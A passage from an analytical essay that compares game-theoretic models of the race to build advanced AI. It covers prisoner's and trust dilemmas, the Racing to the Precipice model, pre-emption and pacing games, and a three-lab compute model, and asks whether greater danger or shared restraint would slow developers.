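The rival is making the same calculation, so *q* depends on what it expects the developer to do. Suppose each of two developers runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it launches now and a 5 per cent risk if it launches after waiting. A developer that launches while the other waits wins the race. If both launch now or both wait, each has an even chance of winning, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer.

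| | *L* = 0.2 | *L* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| It launches and the other waits | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both wait | 0.57 | 0.855 |
| Both launch | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| It waits and the other launches | 0.16 | 0.64 |

At *L* = 0.2 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by launching whatever the other does, so both launch and get 0.48, although each would get 0.57 if both waited. A promise to wait has little credibility because each developer gains by breaking it.

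At *L* = 0.8, the game is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, like the "Trust" world in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Each developer's best outcome is that both wait, but each would launch if it expected the other to launch. With these numbers, a developer should wait if it is at least 59 per cent sure that the other will wait.

With these risks, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when *L* passes 0.68. A more dangerous technology has the same effect, and even at *L* = 0.2, both developers would prefer mutual waiting to any other outcome if an early launch carried a risk above 43 per cent. Agreement on the size of the danger could therefore help bitter rivals cooperate, though a shared belief that the danger is small could make things worse.

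### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

In these examples, each developer either launches or waits, but real developers can also reduce their precautions gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models a race of this kind. Bostrom cites this model in his footnote.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the losers' precautions.

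A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

A team that drops all its precautions gains one point of score. If *μ* is large, differences in capability usually affect the score by more than that, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If *μ* is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on how much precaution each team takes.

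The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the results below, *Δ* is the gap in capability between the two most capable teams, and safety cannot exceed 1. The risk formulas hold while *μ* is small enough that no team reaches complete safety.

| What each team knows | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
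|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nμ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* for the leader | 1 − *μ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

When no team has any information, all the teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the average gain is *seε*/*μ*. In the cases where the team would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *ε*, for an average loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

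When each team knows only its own capability, the strong teams take more precautions, because they will probably win anyway. The weak ones gamble.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader is as careful as it can be without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s* and the capability gap is *Δ*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ* to win. It would then get about *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a gap of 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and a leader with no gap takes no precautions.

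In the last result, both teams would be better off if either won safely, but neither can bring that about alone. A team that becomes more careful loses to one that has not, and the disaster happens anyway. In the launch threshold, *q* and *r* have both risen to 100 per cent, which makes any risk worth taking. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach this point through a ratchet, in which each reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

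The formulas give these risks of disaster for particular races:

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and neither does a larger *μ*. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely the more teams there are. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

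The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take large risks. Publishing everyone's capability can be worse, because a leader then takes risks whenever a rival is close behind, however capable both of them are. At low enmity and low *μ*, publishing everyone's capability is instead safer than telling each team only its own, as in the last row of the table.

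In 2013 the paper compared real AI research to the case of complete ignorance, because people knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build. Developers today publish scores on the same benchmarks and can try each other's products, so they are probably much closer to the public-information case.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions brings little advantage. They note that secrecy might reduce the danger in some races but would also make trust harder to build. Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model does show that rational teams with accurate information can run enormous risks that none of them wants.

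### Luck, and the loser's precautions

The top score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, so even a tiny saving on safety can change the result of a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They consider two states whose net performance *k* is capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

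exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) / [exp(*mk*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>2</sub>)].

The parameter *m*, called the decisiveness of the race, measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. It does not measure whether victory would bring a decisive strategic advantage. With a performance gap of 0.2, the better-performing state wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

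States are more careful when luck plays a larger part in who wins, because giving up safety then hardly improves their odds. As *m* approaches zero, both states choose complete safety. Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer on balance, because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks.

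The value of *m* probably rises as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. If AI follows the same path, the temptation to cut corners will be strongest near the end, when the systems are most powerful. They also warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could create the same temptation early by making states think *m* is higher than it is.

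The original model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, the runner-up may also test or deploy dangerous systems. When both states' precautions affect the risk, each has less reason to take its own, since the other can still cause a disaster and also shares the benefit of any added safety. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's choose a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless they were already at the maximum.

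Emery-Xu and his co-authors say enmity can come from ordinary hostility between states or from the size of the prize. Two bitter enemies developing a slightly better fighter jet have little reason to take wild risks, because the loser is only a little worse off. But if an actor believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, even a moderately unfriendly rival's victory would look terrible, whether or not the belief is correct.

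### Waiting for a safer version

Unlike these two models, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets an actor delay its launch until it understands the technology better. Two states gain knowledge at random over time, through three levels. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

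*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a race is most dangerous when it is neck and neck and information is public. Stafford and his co-authors, however, find that a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader. A state that is somewhat behind may gamble on a crude version of the technology if it could still win with it and is hostile enough to the leader. It does not gamble if it is hopelessly behind or could live with losing. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better and has a fair chance of reaching the safe level first. The leader may also launch early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency to take risks after falling behind.

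The paper's other main finding is that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions as soon as possible if each attempt carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster. Above 20 per cent, both wait at first, and if the laggard catches up they use the weaker version. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions as soon as possible instead of waiting.

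The same thing can happen to the single developer in the friendlier race, whose launch threshold was 12.8 per cent. If its current risk is 15 per cent, it waits, and the total chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. If its engineers then reduce the risk to 12 per cent, it launches, and the total chance rises to 12 per cent. A larger improvement, to below 10 per cent, would make everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be better to hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one. They do not object to safety research in general, and find that it clearly reduces the danger when states would deploy their most powerful versions anyway.

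In this model too, more enmity never reduces the danger. The draft covers only enmities below 1, so both states would always rather lose than suffer a disaster. Even so, they may launch recklessly in many cases.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that racing is self-defeating from two premises borrowed from advocates of racing. One is that the first state to have superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and care above all about their own security. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise, but they use both to explain the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power.

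A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack its rival's data centers and chip factories while it still can, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes that it hopes will not start a nuclear war. The United States could avoid such an attack if China did not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could also try to keep its own project secret, but that would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but the race would then be too close to leave any time for safety.

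A system's abilities would probably have to improve very suddenly to give one state a decisive lead, and control methods that worked on earlier systems might then fail. Even if those methods still worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their argument only if the column player's payoff is read first.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will, compared with 59 per cent in the example above. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument,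 accordingly claims that the worse a race would be, the more states will tolerate imperfect verification of an agreement.

The argument requires that a state prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Suppose a state values its own safe victory at 1, a world without superintelligence at 0.9, and any failure at 0. If it has an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of the three dangers, its chance of winning safely is 51 per cent, so it would much rather keep the world without superintelligence. It would still prefer that world if each chance were 95 per cent, which would give it an 86 per cent chance of winning safely. It would race only if each chance were about 97 per cent or higher.

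This result depends heavily on the figure of 0.9, however, which fits the premise that states want security and have little desire to dominate others. A government that expected to decline without superintelligence, or that badly wanted the medical and economic benefits, might rate the present world at 0.5. It would then race even with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each danger.

Restraint also has to last, because if both states pause and then resume the race, each still has an even chance of losing. Under the premise of decisive military advantage, losing is about as bad as a catastrophe, so *L* is close to zero. With the risks in the two-developer table, the race is then a prisoner's dilemma unless an early launch is more than 52.5 per cent likely to end in disaster. The trust dilemma therefore depends on states believing that an agreement could keep superintelligence from being built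 for a long time. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its huge data centers. This is less convincing if the project belongs to a company that already runs huge data centers for its customers.

In a trust dilemma, the best response to a racing rival is to race. Calling racing self-defeating is therefore misleading, because it suggests that a state would do better to stay out even if its rival raced. Suppose that, in the two-developer table, a second racer adds a chance *w* of a war as bad as a catastrophe. Staying out is then better only if *w* is greater than (1 − *L*)/(1 + *L*), which is 11 per cent when *L* is 0.8 and 67 per cent when *L* is 0.2. When *L* is zero, even an almost certain war would not be enough. The belief that losing would be intolerable makes states want to race, and it also makes them hardest to persuade to stop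 alone.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build one. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, since 10 per cent is the lower risk.

The United States would hold back if it thought a safe Chinese victory more than half as good as its own and expected the Chinese system to be safe. It would also hold back if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing raises this chance, because it makes opponents more likely to race. An American government that treated the 20 per cent as fixed could therefore race in response to a threat that its own racing had helped to create.

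## What recent models of the AI race find

The danger a developer adds by launching depends partly on what its rivals would have done anyway. Economists and philosophers who have modelled the AI race since late 2025 make very different assumptions about this, so they disagree about whether a large enough danger would stop the race.

### Shared ruin in a pre-emption game

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has the bleakest result. Two players, roughly the United States and China, can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

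- *V*, the value of a safe AGI
- *I*, the leader's cost of deploying it
- *S*, the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero
- *π*, the probability that the system is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research
- *D*, the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe

The leader's payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

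The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it doesn't affect which of the two a player would rather be. A player therefore deploys to take the lead once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large *D* is. But the leader's payoff is positive only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because players deploy there even though they expect a net loss.

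Suppose that deploying lowers a player's payoff by 1, a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 20, the follower gets nothing and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A player then deploys if AGI is worth more than 1.25, although deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. If AGI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower 4, so each would rather lead. If a catastrophe instead lowered each player's payoff by 100, the upper threshold would rise to 26.25 and the lower one would stay at 1.25.

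Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that waits survives with a payoff of about zero. Waiting carries no comparable loss to offset the cost of war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. This ordinary logic of deterrence does not apply to Bostrom's safe first strike.

The cancellation needs a strong assumption, which is that if the player waits, its rival will immediately deploy a system that is exactly as dangerous. To see what happens without it, let *p* be the risk if the player deploys and *R* the total risk if it waits. When the winner takes everything, the player prefers to deploy if

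(1 − *p*)*V* > *I* + (*p* − *R*)*D*.

*D* drops out only when *p* equals *R*. The table fixes the player's own risk at 20 per cent and gives the value AGI must have for the player to deploy.

| What happens if the player waits | Total risk from waiting | Value needed if *D* = 20 | Value needed if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys an equally risky system | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| The rival deploys that system half the time, and otherwise nobody does | 10% | 3.75 | 13.75 |
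| Nobody deploys | 0% | 6.25 | 26.25 |
| The rival deploys a riskier system | 30% | Any | Any |

A larger potential catastrophe deters a player from launching if the launch would add to the total risk. It makes no difference if the launch would only replace an equally dangerous one, and it encourages a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan derives this last effect himself and calls it a "saviour premium". It gives the strongest reason to hurry to players who worry most about catastrophe and trust themselves more than their rivals.

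Tan defends the assumption by saying that he is describing the end of a race already under way, when a player must expect its rival to deploy. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if the harm from misaligned AGI would exceed the first mover's gain. But a government near the end of a race still has to judge whether its rival is about to launch. Safety also increases with time in Tan's formula, so if both players waited another year, whichever system came first would be less dangerous. Comparing the leader with the follower at a single moment omits that benefit.

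In the example with *D* = 20, a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until AGI was worth 11.25. Tan proposes two ways to make the players wait that long. One is to share the prize, and in this example it would be enough to give the follower 44 per cent. The other is to make the leader post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan puts the necessary collateral at 2*D*, or 40, and concedes that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin. In his formula, however, the leader forfeits the collateral only if the system fails. If the leader forfeited it for any uncertified launch, as he describes in words, collateral of 8 would be enough.

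### Two states that can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models a race between two states in which restraint by one reduces the danger. Each state can race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk that its system causes a catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down but removes that risk. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the loser gets nothing.

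The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on the technological uncertainty *σ*. When *σ* is small, a little extra speed usually decides the race. If two states are equal and *σ* is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time.

For equal states, with *B* = 0.15/*σ*, a state keeps to a mutual pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)/0.3 − 1,

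and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/0.3 − 1.

These formulas give the following minimum costs of catastrophe, measured in safe victories:

| | Keeps to a mutual pause | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, keeping a moratorium is in each state's interest as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize makes pausing easier, and so does more uncertainty, as in the model by Emery-Xu et al.

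A gap in capability makes the moratorium harder to reach. If *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and one state has a lead of 0.2, that state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause. The laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, and it will do so unless the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 3.6. The leader will pause even if the laggard races once the harm exceeds 1.4. Between those values the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and his co-authors call "Subversion".

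The model's definition of a pause considerably strengthens the case for a moratorium. Two states that pause still compete, and one eventually builds a superintelligence with no risk and no penalty for the delay. The model has no outcome in which neither state builds superintelligence, as would happen under a lasting ban. The assumption that a pause would reduce the risk to zero also seems optimistic.

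Roussel and his co-authors argue that *C* is rising in the eyes of governments, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of state safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but we can't tell from them whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, or 16 times as bad. They acknowledge that competition still dominates, but say that a moratorium "may be closer than commonly assumed".

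### Firms that watch and respond

Tan's players and Roussel's states decide once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment in response to each other. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety, meaning alignment research or society's preparedness, improves at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a racing firm's speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

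Firms that advance together exactly as fast as safety run no risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm slows to the speed of safety while the other keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more. What the firms do depends on how the hazard compares with these two rates:

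- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between the two rates, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

(The hazard grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, so the comparison uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

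With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety moving half as fast as a racing firm, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a slightly more capable firm considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will keep racing after that, the leader races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of only 1.5 per cent. If the rival will settle into pacing once the two are level, the leader prefers to slow down.

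When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms face a trust dilemma, which is a Type-2a vulnerability by Bostrom's coordination test. When the hazard is low, they would race even if they could make a binding agreement, because the extra profit outweighs the risk to their profits.

Pacing depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh model internal deployment as a lag between building a capability and revealing it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival cannot undo, so at a middling hazard, firms keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. They can tolerate a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, given the figures for *α*, *β* and *g* above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard. Evaluators who worked inside the companies and reported on unreleased models would in effect shorten the lag.

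In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms cannot resume development once they stop. The danger in the model comes from developing more advanced technology, so a firm that stops can keep selling what it has already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, there is a level of capability beyond which neither will go. At that level, the hazard of going further exceeds the proportional gain in profit even for a firm whose rival has already stopped, so each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will too.

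Racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, or if each suspects that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may wait for that news before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, and only much better monitoring restores it.

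### Three labs and a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI labs and gives dates and percentages for it. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

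In one model of a race between three labs, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its existing business, and one also wins a prize equal to half of the industry's final value. The prize is commercial leadership, not military or political dominance. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
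|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race in which each lab counts all the harm it causes | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |

Gan's figures for the race itself are inputs rather than predictions. He takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then makes the contest just strong enough for racing labs to choose a research share of 50 per cent. From these he calculates how much slower and safer the race would be under a common rule that maximized the labs' joint value.

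The common rule gives research only 0.06 per cent of a lab's computing power, but this is not quite a complete halt, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. By the end of the 69 months, that share would be more than the lab's total computing power at the start.

Two forces make the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. The first is the contest, in which each lab gains by taking the prize from the others, but the three together gain nothing because one of them will win it anyway. The second is the risk externality, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each lab ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two.

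Gan compares the forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Let *N* be the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *k* the strength of the contest and *v* the prize's share of the industry's value. A common rule accepts the delay if the reduction is at least *r*, which is 0.25 per cent. A racing lab requires

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*v*,

or about 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from the externality and 7.5 from the contest.

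Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm it does gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

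Gan also runs the model with a 25 per cent risk at full speed. The common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. If the full-speed risk were below about 12 per cent, discounting and the externality alone would push the labs past a research share of 50 per cent.

In the contest that Gan's result requires, a lab a full year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55 per cent of the time. So if his other assumptions hold, labs could race very dangerously without expecting anything close to a decisive strategic advantage.

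The risk rises with the number of labs, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of doom. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

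They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below this size. They conclude that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor could each help in some conditions. But mergers would also leave fewer people in control of the technology, which is one of the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap*.

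### Publication, lone restraint and the White House accord

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the three labs in Gan's model would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each lab's research would speed up all three equally, leaving it no private gain to weigh against the shared danger.

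This requires complete and immediate publication. A lab that published after six months would keep a six-month head start, and any research it kept secret would restore part of the contest. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. A government worried about another country winning would probably see that as a decisive objection.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three:

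| Capability research at the restrained lab | Capability research at its rivals | Risk if only that lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even a lab that nearly stops its capability research achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 per cent, but if the prize were smaller relative to the labs' existing businesses, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

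Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, and concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's set-up, because the accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so each gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

Audits could still reduce the risk if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would respond by putting 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 per cent. A 21-point fall would be a large benefit from an agreement that does not slow anyone down, but Gan does not model whether the audits would work.

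### Does a greater danger stop the race?

In all of these models that compare lone with joint restraint, joint restraint does more. In the top row of Roussel's table, the cost of catastrophe needed to make a state keep to a mutual pause is less than a fifth of that needed to make it pause alone. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model assumes that the winner keeps the prize while everyone suffers the catastrophe, and that assumption by itself tends to make lone restraint unattractive.

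On whether a greater danger restrains the players, the results conflict.

| Model | Effect on the risk when one player holds back | Does a greater danger restrain the players? |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | None | A larger loss does not |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Falls from 15 to 12 per cent between equal states | Yes, above a threshold |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A leader level with safety can remove it until its rival catches up | Yes, above a threshold |
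| *Racing to Ruin* | None, unless the rival also stops | Yes, if the firms trust each other and see each other stop quickly |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Falls from 75 to 57 per cent | Yes, if delay makes the systems safer |

The models disagree mostly because of the differences in the middle column. If holding back does not improve safety, the severity of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. If it does, directly or by persuading a rival to slow down, that improvement is worth more the worse the catastrophe would be. Tan's assumption that holding back does not improve safety fits a race in which several rivals are days away from launching similar systems. It fits poorly when one developer is well ahead, because that developer's launch plainly adds to the danger. Even in Tan's example, the probability of catastrophe affects the decision. Raising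 that probability from 20 to 80 per cent makes the prize less likely, which raises the threshold for deploying from 1.25 to 5.

A small danger may be the hardest to manage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reducing the hazard from just above the lower cut-off to just below it makes permanent pacing impossible. Stafford and his co-authors similarly warn that a safety improvement can set off a race. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety favours pacing, because firms that keep level with it give up less growth. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which typically cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Most of the benefit remains, so neither result is an argument against safety research.

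The models also treat information differently. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams choose their precautions only once, and openness can be dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to what they see, so openness lets them reward restraint. In Gan's, labs publish the findings themselves, which eliminates the lead. A policy of "transparency" could mean any of these kinds of openness.

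### What assumed payoffs cannot show

Nobody has measured how large the winner's advantage would be, how strong the contest is, or how bad a catastrophe would be for a government. Modelers choose these numbers, or fit them to someone else's scenario, and then work out what rational players would do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of doom. This is an honest way to present such a model, because large enough changes to the numbers can often change the result from racing to pausing.

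The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lose only their future profits in a disaster, and the labs in Gan's model lose only their commercial value, so human extinction is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Real executives presumably also want to stay alive, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they counted wider losses. But the players in both models also know exactly how the hazard depends on what they build. This leaves out disagreement about the hazard, which could make a real launch more likely.

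When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the mathematics does not determine which one the firms will reach. That may depend on their leaders, their governments and how each has behaved before.

Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because he expects AGI to bring its first owner dominance in every domain. If the follower got 40 per cent of the value, AGI would have to be worth five times as much before anyone deployed early. At 50 per cent, nobody would deploy early just to be first.

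## Whether being first would bring a decisive advantage

Tan expects the second developer to get almost nothing. For that to happen, a lead of a few months would have to grow into a large gap in capability, and the leader would have to turn that into power over rivals that have nuclear weapons. How much the lead grows depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The lead's military value depends on what AI could do to submarines, missiles and command systems, and on how quickly a country could build the equipment needed.

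### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if AI systems improved themselves fast enough, the leading project might complete this process before any other project began it. *Against racing to AGI* quotes a 2024 passage in which Aschenbrenner expected the winner's advantage to be economic as well as military.

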